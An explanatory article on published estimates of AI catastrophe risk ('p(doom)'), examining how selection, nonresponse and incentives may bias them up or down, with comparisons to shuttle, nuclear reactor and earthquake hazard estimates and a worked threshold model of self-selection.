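# Who estimates the risk of AI catastrophe, and whether their estimates err high or low

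## AI catastrophe estimates and the ways their makers are selected

An AI catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a comparably severe outcome, such as the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Its informal name, "p(doom)", came from online forums and spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. Researchers, company founders, forecasters and journalists have published such estimates, and people cite them as evidence in debates over how governments should regulate AI.

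Almost everyone who estimates the risk of AI catastrophe chose to work on AI, study its dangers, or answer a question about it. If those choices are correlated with beliefs about the danger, the published estimates may be biased in one direction. The direction of bias is whether a group's estimates tend to lie above or below the true risk.

Individual estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe cover nearly the whole scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who thinks the probability is effectively zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. Group medians, or middle answers, are near the low end. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a median of 5% for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment,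 with no time limit. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median of 3% for AI reducing the human population below 5,000 by 2100, while superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave 0.38% (Hadshar with the Forecasting Research Institute). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the probability of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*). The estimate is his own, not Anthropic's (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*).

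These figures differ in the outcome they measure and, just as importantly, in the time span they cover. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, four times their figure for extinction. For extinction by 2050, the same experts gave 1.1%. Hubinger's number is at least nine times that, for a period that ends about fourteen years sooner. Part of the gap may be due to when the forecasts were made, since the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

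### Numbers without past cases

A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can't count asteroid catastrophes, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate the risk of larger ones that no one has seen. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that discusses both examples, argues that neither method works for AI. The past events people use as comparisons (animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, accidents with mass deaths) are weak evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Because there is also no theory linking what we can observe today to these outcomes, forecasters have to rely on judgement.

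The essay concludes that governments should not use the numbers. One can accept its criticism of the numbers without accepting that conclusion. Grace and colleagues also call their respondents' answers educated guesses, but argue that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make such guesses.

Some estimators break the question into steps. This makes the judgement easier to inspect, but it is still judgement. One of the estimates that Hadshar lists for comparison comes from Carlsmith, who asked about AI systems capable of seeking power, with 2070 as his horizon. He gave 65% to such systems becoming feasible and affordable to build, and 80% to strong incentives to build and deploy them. He then gave 40% to safe versions being much harder to make than versions that are dangerous but superficially attractive, and 65% to some deployed systems seeking power in ways that do very large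 damage, on the order of a trillion dollars. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so they multiply:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 14% for the damage. His figure for an existential catastrophe is lower, at 5%. Someone ten percentage points more worried at each of the four steps would arrive at about 25% for the damage, and someone ten points less worried would arrive at about 6%. A leaning that would be hard to notice at any single step can therefore produce a fourfold difference in the result, and if everyone in a group shares the leaning, discussion within the group is unlikely to expose it.

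The wording of a question also affects the answers, sometimes by far more than any plausible difference in belief. In a related study that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was worded. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. People used to working with probabilities may be less affected by wording, but it shouldn't be assumed that they are unaffected.

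There has been little chance to check estimates of AI catastrophe against outcomes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed forecasts on an easier question, when AI will match humans at most economically valuable work. They found that even this field lacks forecasts whose outcomes are known, which are needed to judge forecasters' accuracy. They also found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Discussion did not resolve such disagreement in the 2022 tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither specialists nor superforecasters had materially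 changed the other group's views. The estimates a group produces therefore depend largely on the views its members already held, and so on who was selected to take part.

### Who joins, who answers, who speaks

Self-selection occurs when people's decisions to enter a field, answer a survey or speak in public are connected with their views. If researchers ignored a questionnaire only because they were busy, and busy researchers were no more or less worried than others, the remaining answers would still be a fair sample.

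Selection can occur when people choose a field. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a main motive for becoming an AI researcher is the belief that AI can change the world, and that someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear that its effects will be terrible. This selection should be stronger among AI safety researchers, who study or try to reduce dangers from AI, because few people would devote a career to a danger they thought imaginary.

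Field asked 111 people with AI training or experience how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that others generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Only about ten of the 111 were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme, so the size of the gap is only a rough estimate. A single survey also cannot show whether the safety researchers were worried before they joined the field or became worried through what they learned. Selection could also make AI company staff less worried, if people who think the technology very dangerous refuse to help build it.

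It can enter again when someone asks a question and only some people answer. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when those who answer a survey differ on the question from those who do not. For an average it has a simple form:

error = share who did not answer × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not)

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 15% of the invited researchers took part. A response rate this low leaves room for a large bias but isn't evidence of one, because the bias also depends on how much the respondents differ from everyone else invited. If, hypothetically, the other 85% would have given answers five percentage points lower on average, the survey's average would be 4.25 points above that of everyone invited. The bias would be zero if the two groups had the same average. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague about the subject to make a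 difference between the groups less likely.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who came to Harvard University in March 2026 for a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who completed questionnaires both before and after the event, the median estimate beforehand was 50% for extinction or severe disempowerment. This is ten times the median for a similar outcome in the survey of AI researchers, although the Harvard question assumed that AI development would go on unimpeded. The figure should not be read as the view of Harvard, since a book with that title attracts people who already take the danger seriously.

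By the end of the event, the median had risen to 70%. Among attendees who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. A survey taken only at the end could not have separated the effect of who attended from the effect of the event on their estimates.

The estimates in the news come from people who decided to publish them, often at a charged moment. Hubinger, for example, wrote after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the risks. Alarmed people have more reason to speak up than people who think there is little to report, and this pushes the public numbers upwards. Stating less concern in public than one holds in private pushes them down, and employees of AI companies have obvious reasons to do this. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of downplaying the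 potential power of what they build. The Los Angeles Times also gives the cynics' view that prominent people at the largest companies stress the danger because they want regulation that would keep new competitors out. On that view, some of the people who speak publicly overstate their concern.

Several of these filters can affect a single estimate. To be counted among the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, a person had to enter a relevant field, sign up, and stay for months. Readers commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that, across all the risks the tournament covered, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement much concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

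### Relative bias, absolute bias and scatter

Evidence about selection bears directly on relative bias, the gap between the people heard and the wider group they stand for, such as survey respondents and all AI researchers. The regulator and the public care about absolute bias, the gap between a group's estimates and the true risk. The two are connected:

absolute bias of the people heard = relative bias + absolute bias of the wider group

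Suppose respondents average 5%, but the average would be 3% if all AI researchers answered. The relative bias is two points upwards, and correcting for selection lowers the estimate to 3%. If the true risk is 1%, the correction reduces the error from four points to two, but if the true risk is 10%, the respondents' average is already five points too low and the correction increases the error to seven.

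Better surveys can measure relative bias, by following up with people who did not reply or by comparing occupations, but not how far the wider group's estimates are from the truth. Anyone who concludes that the risk is lower than the worried think, because the worried are over-represented, must therefore also assume that the wider group is about right, or at least not far too low. The argument from reticence needs a similar assumption, because insiders can be perfectly candid about their beliefs and still be wrong.

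"True risk" is hard to define for an event that can happen only once. It sensibly means the probability that the available evidence supports when someone reasons about it without error. Waiting does not straightforwardly reveal this probability, because the 3% forecasters and the 0.38% forecasters both expect humanity to reach 2100 without an AI catastrophe.

In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12% for extinction by 2100. With a spread that wide, many of them must be far from the truth, but the spread doesn't show whether the group as a whole is too high or too low. Widely scattered estimates can still centre on the right answer, and closer agreement wouldn't rule out a shared error.

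Grace and colleagues note that an average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate even when the individual predictions are poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel. An error that everyone shares does not cancel, however many people take part. The choice between mean and median also matters when answers are this spread out. The survey answers with a median of 5% have a mean of 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers, and both are valid summaries.

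### Why the direction matters

Suppose a regulator refuses permission for any activity with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and the estimate for an AI project is 3%. Taken at face value, the estimate rules the project out. If it is ten times too high, the risk is 0.3% and the project passes. If it is ten times too low, the risk is about 30%, and the regulator may need to do much more than refuse this one project. A regulator who knows that such estimates tend to be wrong by a factor of ten, but not in which direction, can only place the risk between 0.3% and 30%, which isn't enough to decide whether to permit the project.

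At an estimate of 3%, the project fails, and it would pass only if that estimate were too high. If the regulator had started from a figure like the superforecasters' 0.38%, the project would pass, and only an underestimate could change that. A tenfold underestimate, for example, would mean the risk was actually 3.8%.

Some people think the estimates are too high, because worried people are more likely to join the field, answer the surveys and speak in public. Others think they are too low, because industry incentives and reticence lead people to state lower numbers, and because past engineering estimates mostly understated hazards. A third group thinks nobody can know yet, because it will take many decades to find out whose forecasts were more accurate, as Hadshar says of the tournament.

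## The case from engineering that risk estimates tend to be too low

Nobody has been able to check an estimate of AI catastrophe against an outcome, but engineers have estimated the risk of rare disasters for decades, and some of those disasters have since happened. In the best-known cases the official figure was too low, sometimes by a factor of more than a thousand. If experts usually underestimate the risks of dangerous technologies, published estimates of AI risk may also be too low.

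### The space shuttle

NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates from within the programme of the probability of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

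NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights by July 2005 (The New York Times, 2005), and it retired the fleet in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million, compared with about 39% if the engineers' estimate had been right. The managers' estimate was too low by a factor of roughly 1,500, while the engineers' estimate fits the record well.

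NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket launches, a rough failure rate of 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. He thought careful inspection might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no people, and that a crewed vehicle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

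Managers also treated near misses as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so Feynman took the damage as a warning that nobody fully understood the joint.

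Decades later, NASA's safety office recalculated the risk of the early flights using what it had learned from 30 years of flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes the method. According to a news report carried by collectSPACE, the office put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the Challenger disaster. By those figures, even the engineers' estimates were about ten times too low. But the recalculated risk may be too high, because it implies that NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster without losing a shuttle.

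Other new launch vehicles have also failed significantly more often on their early flights than risk assessments predicted, according to Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*. The analysts had typically modelled a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience had removed many of the early faults. A risk estimate for any new technology can be too low for the same reason, if the estimator pictures the version that will exist once people have learned to build it.

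### Core melts in nuclear reactors

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American plants of the relevant types had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, so the team, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, had no past cases to count. They drew event trees, which trace what could follow an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, depending on which safety systems work. For each system they also drew a fault tree, which traces its failure back to the pumps, valves and operator errors that could cause it. They then combined the probabilities of all the paths they had found to get the total. They allowed for an error of a factor of five in either direction, and thought it unlikely that they had missed an accident that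 would significantly change the overall risk.

In March 1979, less than four years after the team published its estimate, part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Even if 100 American reactors had run for four full years, the team's central estimate would have implied only a 2% chance of a core melt in that time, and the top of its range about 10%.

No American power plant has had a core melt since. One hundred reactors running for fifty years, roughly the American experience since 1975, add up to 5,000 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of melts in that time is 0.25, and there has been one. This suggests that the estimate was about four times too low, which is within the team's stated margin, and a single event isn't enough to distinguish a fourfold error from bad luck.

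The record abroad is somewhat worse. In 2011, after an earthquake and tsunami, three reactors melted at Fukushima in Japan. They were boiling-water reactors, one of the two types that Rasmussen's team had studied, though only in American plants. Counting Fukushima as one accident and excluding Chernobyl, because its design was different, brings the total to two. At 1 in 20,000, a fleet of 400 reactors would take a century to produce two accidents, and the world's reactors have not run nearly that long. The estimate again looks too low, but by a factor of a few, far less than the shuttle managers' factor of 1,500.

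In a later history, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that some officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which first sponsored the study, wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe. It also says that the team presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified. According to the *TMI-2 Reports Summary*, outside reviewers found shortcomings in the study but still considered it the most complete picture of accident probabilities then available.

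Rasmussen's team gave the worst accidents a far lower probability than an earlier estimate had. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission used a poll of experts to estimate the chance of an accident that could kill 3,400 people at around one in a million per reactor per year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Rasmussen's team put the chance of an accident that killed 3,300 at about one in a billion. No American reactor accident has killed anywhere near that many people, so it is not yet possible to tell from experience which estimate is closer.

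### When the analysis itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general reason to expect very small estimates to be too low. An analyst who reports a risk of one in a billion has calculated it on the assumption that the analysis is sound. But the underlying theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, or someone may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. Let X be the catastrophe and A the analysis being sound. Because A is either true or false, the probability of X has two parts:

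P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The analyst supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe X if analysis A is sound. The overall probability, P(X), also depends on the chance that the analysis is unsound and the risk if it is.

Suppose that an analyst estimates a risk at one in a million, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis fails, and that the risk would then be 1%:

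0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The result is about 11 in a million, and ten of those eleven come from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Now suppose that the estimate is 20%, with a 20% chance that the analysis fails and the same 1% risk if it does:

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.162

The estimate falls to about 16%. Subtracting the original estimate from both sides of the formula shows why the two cases differ:

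P(X) − P(X|A) = P(not A) × [P(X|not A) − P(X|A)]

Doubt about an analysis moves the risk estimate towards what it would be without that analysis. Ord and colleagues likewise argue that this correction raises extremely small estimates, because practically any other figure would be higher, and lowers extremely high ones.

Correcting for the chance of faulty reasoning could raise or lower most estimates of AI risk. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If each group's reasoning has a 20% chance of failing, and the risk in that case is 1%, the experts' figure falls to 2.6% and the superforecasters' rises to 0.5%. If the risk in that case is 10%, both rise, to 4.4% and 2.3%. The result depends heavily on the risk when the reasoning fails, which is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues, discussing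 the safety of a particle collider, say that "we really have very little idea" what it should be.

Applying the formula can also correct for the same error twice, since a forecaster who gives 3% as an overall judgement may already have allowed for being wrong. The formula suits estimates built from explicit steps, such as Carlsmith's. His product of probabilities covers only catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power, so it leaves out any that come about in another way, just as Rasmussen's team left out any accident they had not thought of.

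Analyses fail often enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a model in which between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Such mistakes happen even when the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons for the Castle Bravo nuclear test, but the actual yield was 15 megatons because their model had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

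A flawed analysis does not always understate the danger. Physicists had calculated that a collider at Brookhaven in New York State had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing matter that could destroy the Earth. They based this partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions in space. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Correcting for this gave an even lower limit, of less than one in a trillion per year.

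The size of an estimate also limits how far it can be too low, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The shuttle managers' estimate could be 1,500 times too low because it was only 1 in 100,000. An estimate of 3% can be at most about 33 times too low, and an estimate of 10% at most ten times, but either could be a thousand times too high.

### Estimates that investigators never examine

Feynman wrote his appendix because a shuttle had broken apart. Governments rarely investigate dams that haven't failed, so people mostly study the estimates that came before accidents. Suppose that 1,000 plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster, and that their engineers have estimated it correctly. On average, one plant will have a disaster. Investigators will find the 1 in 1,000 estimate in that plant's files, and it will look far too low even though all 1,000 estimates were right.

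*Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* (Vanneste, Stein and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this effect with earthquakes. Several recent large earthquakes had shaken the ground harder than official hazard maps indicated. The researchers simulated an area's shaking many times using the same assumptions as its map, so the map was correct by construction. The average shaking agreed with the map, but the rare large earthquakes produced much stronger shaking than it showed. Someone who studied only those earthquakes would have wrongly concluded that the map underestimated the hazard.

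The shuttle managers' error is too large to explain as an unlucky case that drew attention. If their figure were right, only about one programme in a million would have two or more losses, and there have never been a million space programmes. Three Mile Island, with a chance of between 2% and 10%, is much easier to explain this way. Cross and Vesely's finding is less open to this objection because it covers new launch vehicles in general.

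### Earthquake maps and false alarms

A fairer test compares a whole class of estimates with the full record, including the years when nothing happened. *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2024) does this for five countries or regions. A typical hazard map shows the level of shaking that each place should exceed about once in T years. If the map is right, the share of places that exceed that level during t years of records should be about 1 − e^(−t/T). For California, with a 475-year map and 162 years of records, the expected share is 29%, but the actual share was 6%.

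| Region | Return period of map (years) | Length of records (years) | Places expected to exceed the map | Places that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 475 | 162 | 29% | 6% |
| Japan | 475 | 510 | 66% | 27% |
| Nepal | 475 | 379 | 55% | 7% |
| France | 475 | 507 | 66% | 34% |
| Italy | 2,500 | 1,008 | 33% | 3% |

Salditch and colleagues trace most of the gap, which looks like a large overestimate in every region, to a problem in the comparison. The maps forecast ground motion as an instrument would record it, while the historical records describe what people felt and what fell down. Researchers need an equation to convert one into the other, and the standard equations exaggerate the effects of strong motion. Correcting this for California removed 40% to 70% of the discrepancy, and the researchers found no evidence of a systematic fault in the hazard models. Seth Stein, one of the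 researchers, says in Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred* (2024) that maps may overpredict shaking in some places and underpredict it in others.

*Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* compares three models with about fifty years of instrument readings from 143 stations, which need no conversion. All three models tended to predict too many instances of the more common levels of shaking, although problems in assembling the sample may have affected this result. The models were compatible with the readings for rarer levels, but this was an easy test to pass because fifty years contain few such events.

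The earthquake maps are weak evidence that hazard estimates tend to be too high, but they count against a general rule that such estimates are too low. Deliberate caution may partly explain the maps' high estimates. Modellers usually publish the mean of several models, which is higher than the median because a few models give very high values.

If experts often exaggerated dangers, one might expect many false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) collected 88 cases in which critics said that governments had overreacted to a health or environmental hazard, and checked each against the scientific literature. They judged only four to be false alarms: the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiating food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn because a crop disease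 was expected. They classed 28 of the cases as real risks and 32 as undecided. In 11 more, nobody had regulated the supposed hazard, and the other 13 involved wider risks or trade-offs that the critics had neglected.

Four false alarms is very few, given that critics had put forward all 88 cases as overreactions. But Hansen and Tickner counted a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and later evidence gave high confidence that the suspected risk was absent. This excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which frightened many parents but did not lead to regulation. With four false alarms and 28 real risks, the share of false alarms is one in eight. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, the share would be 15 out of 43, or about a third. Hansen and Tickner note that regulators are slow and reluctant to act, which would keep many weak alarms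 off the list.

Their category of real risks also indicates little about the size of each risk. They include acid rain because it harmed some sensitive forests, particularly spruce and fir at high altitude, although a 1996 assessment had not found harm in most forest ecosystems. A prediction that forests would die across America would have greatly overestimated the danger, but they would still classify acid rain as a real risk.

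The swine flu campaign is a clear example of experts worrying too much as a group. After an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, leading influenza specialists met President Ford and voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population. The outbreak fitted three theories about when epidemics return. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and a rare neurological disease was more common among the vaccinated. But Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong given what people knew at the time. An epidemic with, say, a 20% chance of returning would probably not return, so its absence does not prove that the specialists were wrong to worry.

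### Builders and critics

Estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail varied enormously with the estimator's role. According to Feynman, NASA management put it at 1 in 100,000, and engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer consulting for NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman suspected that managers wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep funding them, though he allowed that they might have believed their number.

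Hansen and Tickner cite Shrader-Frechette's similar argument that assessors with a stake in a technology typically underestimate its risks. One reason is that they cannot identify every hazard and usually count the risk from unidentified ones as zero.

The engineering record differs from the AI estimates mainly in who produced the figures. The shuttle and reactor figures came largely from organisations that built, ran or promoted the technology, whereas many AI estimates come from people who are worried about AI. Ord and colleagues observe that wanting a particular answer can lead an advocate of a technology to understate its risk and a protester to overstate it. The shuttle figures are therefore a good reason to distrust an AI developer that reports a one-in-a-million risk from its own product, but not to raise a safety researcher's estimate of 20%. The likely bias of staff at AI companies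 is harder to judge, because some both build the technology and worry about it.

Any list of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, whether drawn up by builders or critics, will leave out some that nobody has thought of. A total calculated from the list will therefore be too low unless the listed risks are overstated. A worried forecaster who gives a single overall figure may already have allowed for the missing risks, but the figure alone does not show whether the allowance was too small or too large.

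## The case that worried estimators make the numbers too high

The shuttle managers who put the chance of losing a crew at 1 in 100,000 had an interest in the programme looking safe. Sceptics see the opposite problem with AI. Many of the people who estimate the risk were already worried about it, and often made an estimate for that reason.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this argument in July 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think AI researchers, AI safety researchers and forecasters all have reasons to overestimate the risk, though their reasons differ slightly.

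### Entering a field and staying in it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that belief in AI's power draws people into AI research, and that the field then reinforces the belief, because newcomers work among people who share it. They think the effect is strongest among AI safety researchers, whose community they call "a bit insular". In their view, stating a high p(doom) has become a way for members to show commitment to the cause.

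A community like this could also change which numbers seem low. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower, or roughly 0.015%. They tell the story to show that people interpret the same number very differently, but it also suggests that 15% can seem moderate to someone who has heard many higher figures.

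Forecasters' estimates may run high, the argument goes, because their community overlaps with effective altruism and with people worried about existential risk, and because a high p(doom) may lead someone to take up forecasting. Evidence from the 2022 tournament fits its experts better than its superforecasters, since far more of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts if they had to choose, because past research found that trained generalists forecast better than specialists. They add that even the superforecasters' numbers may be vast overestimates.

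These biases are hard to correct because forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be checked against a series of past outcomes. If election forecasters leaned towards incumbents, a few elections would expose the error. Without such a test, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, forecasters mostly keep the views they started with. They note that a follow-up to the tournament traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. They also argue that the usual methods of scoring forecasts barely penalise people who overestimate rare events.

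The tournament's incentives may add to the problem. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method known as reciprocal scoring. It assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no better way to predict one another's answers than to seek the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that effort helps much when there is so little evidence to study. Now that the 2022 medians are public, forecasters in a future tournament could also start from those and adjust them slightly. That would keep the estimates near their present level, preserving any existing error without pushing the numbers up.

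More than two years later, with p(doom) prominent in public debate, the pair republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new introduction, they say that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they think putting numbers on forecasts is usually a good habit. In a follow-up, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they object that most commentators consider only two possibilities, that the danger is real and imminent or that the people warning of it are insincere. They defend a third, that the warnings are sincere but wrong. Selection could produce such warnings without anyone lying.

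Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only the reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk. They acknowledge in a note that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate it, but they find those reasons less persuasive and leave them out. They explain that people who want to restrict AI cite high estimates and therefore have to justify them. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who must make the case for a law, but it doesn't help establish whether the estimates are too high. A reader replied under the 2024 essay that uncertainty counts against both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

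Thinking that AI is powerful also does not reliably lead people to think it will be deadly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves decided long ago that AI was important enough to build their careers around, and they expect it to have as much impact as the industrial revolution. Yann LeCun has spent decades building AI and puts the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero.

Other sceptics point to what the worried estimators do not know. The critic Gary Marcus says that most AI insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, worked with colleagues to examine nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as routes to extinction.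 They concluded that extinction "cannot be ruled out", but that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints, according to the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Vermeer calls numerical predictions of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold.

If people who know the obstacles best are less worried, AI specialists may be underrating those obstacles. But AI specialists may have a better idea of how future systems could overcome them. Catastrophe could also come by other routes, so a low risk from each of these three would not show that the total risk is low.

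### A threshold model

A simple model shows how large the effect of selection could be. Suppose the true risk is 1%, and the median guess is also 1%. Guesses about AI catastrophe tend to differ by multiples, so the model uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the guesses follow a bell curve. One standard deviation is a factor of ten, so about two-thirds of people guess between 0.1% and 10%. Everyone who guesses above 5% joins the AI safety field, and nobody else does.

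In base-10 logarithms, the median guess is −2 and the threshold is about −1.3, which is 0.7 standard deviations above the median. About 24% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so 24% of people join. Half of the joiners, or 12% of the whole population, have guesses above the joiners' median. On a bell curve, the point with 12% above it is 1.17 standard deviations above the middle:

joiners' median = 10^(−2 + 1.17) ≈ 0.15, or 15%

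The other 76% stay out. Half of them, or 38% of the population, have guesses below their median, which puts it 0.31 standard deviations below the middle:

everyone else's median = 10^(−2 − 0.31) ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

The joiners' median is 15 times the true risk, although nobody in the model is dishonest or prone to exaggerate. Some people guess too high and others too low, and in the median of the whole population these errors cancel. Among the joiners they do not, because the rule for joining admits only people whose guesses were too high. (The lognormal curve also gives about 2% of people an impossible guess above 100%, but lowering those guesses to 100% leaves every median the same.)

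The model's standard deviation of a factor of ten is not out of line with real disagreement. In the model, the 75th-percentile guess is about 22 times the 25th-percentile guess. Among the tournament's AI experts, the ratio was 48. Selection has a smaller effect if people disagree less. With a standard deviation of a factor of three, the joiners' median would be about 7%.

The rule for joining is much less realistic, because people also join for reasons other than worry. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) describes how Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety just after he received a Fields Medal. Tsimerman was very worried that AI could kill everyone, but he also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Gowers was less worried, but he agreed to join the scientific advisory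 panel of Tsimerman's new institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be. If half of the model's safety researchers had joined for reasons unrelated to their guesses, the field's median guess would fall from 15% to about 7%.

People may also join with estimates much lower than 5%. Gowers points out that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. Someone persuaded by that calculation could join with an estimate of 1%, or even less. With a threshold of 1%, the joiners' median would be 4.7%, and with a threshold of 0.1% it would be only 1.6%. Effective altruism, the movement that sceptics describe as a source of bias, encourages this sort of calculation, so it may draw in people who think a catastrophe is unlikely.

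In all these versions, the people who join have higher estimates than the population they came from, so the relative bias is upwards. The conclusion that their estimates are also above the true risk depends on the starting assumption that the population's median guess is right. The next table keeps the guesses and the 5% threshold the same and changes only the true risk.

| True risk | Joiners' median of 15% | Everyone else's median of 0.5% |
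|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 150 times the true risk | 5 times the true risk |
| 1% | 15 times the true risk | Half the true risk |
| 10% | 1.5 times the true risk | One-twentieth of the true risk |
| 30% | Half the true risk | One-sixtieth of the true risk |

If the true risk is 10%, the worried minority is nearly right and everyone else's guesses are far too low, even though selection worked the same way. No one can tell from the guesses alone which row is correct.

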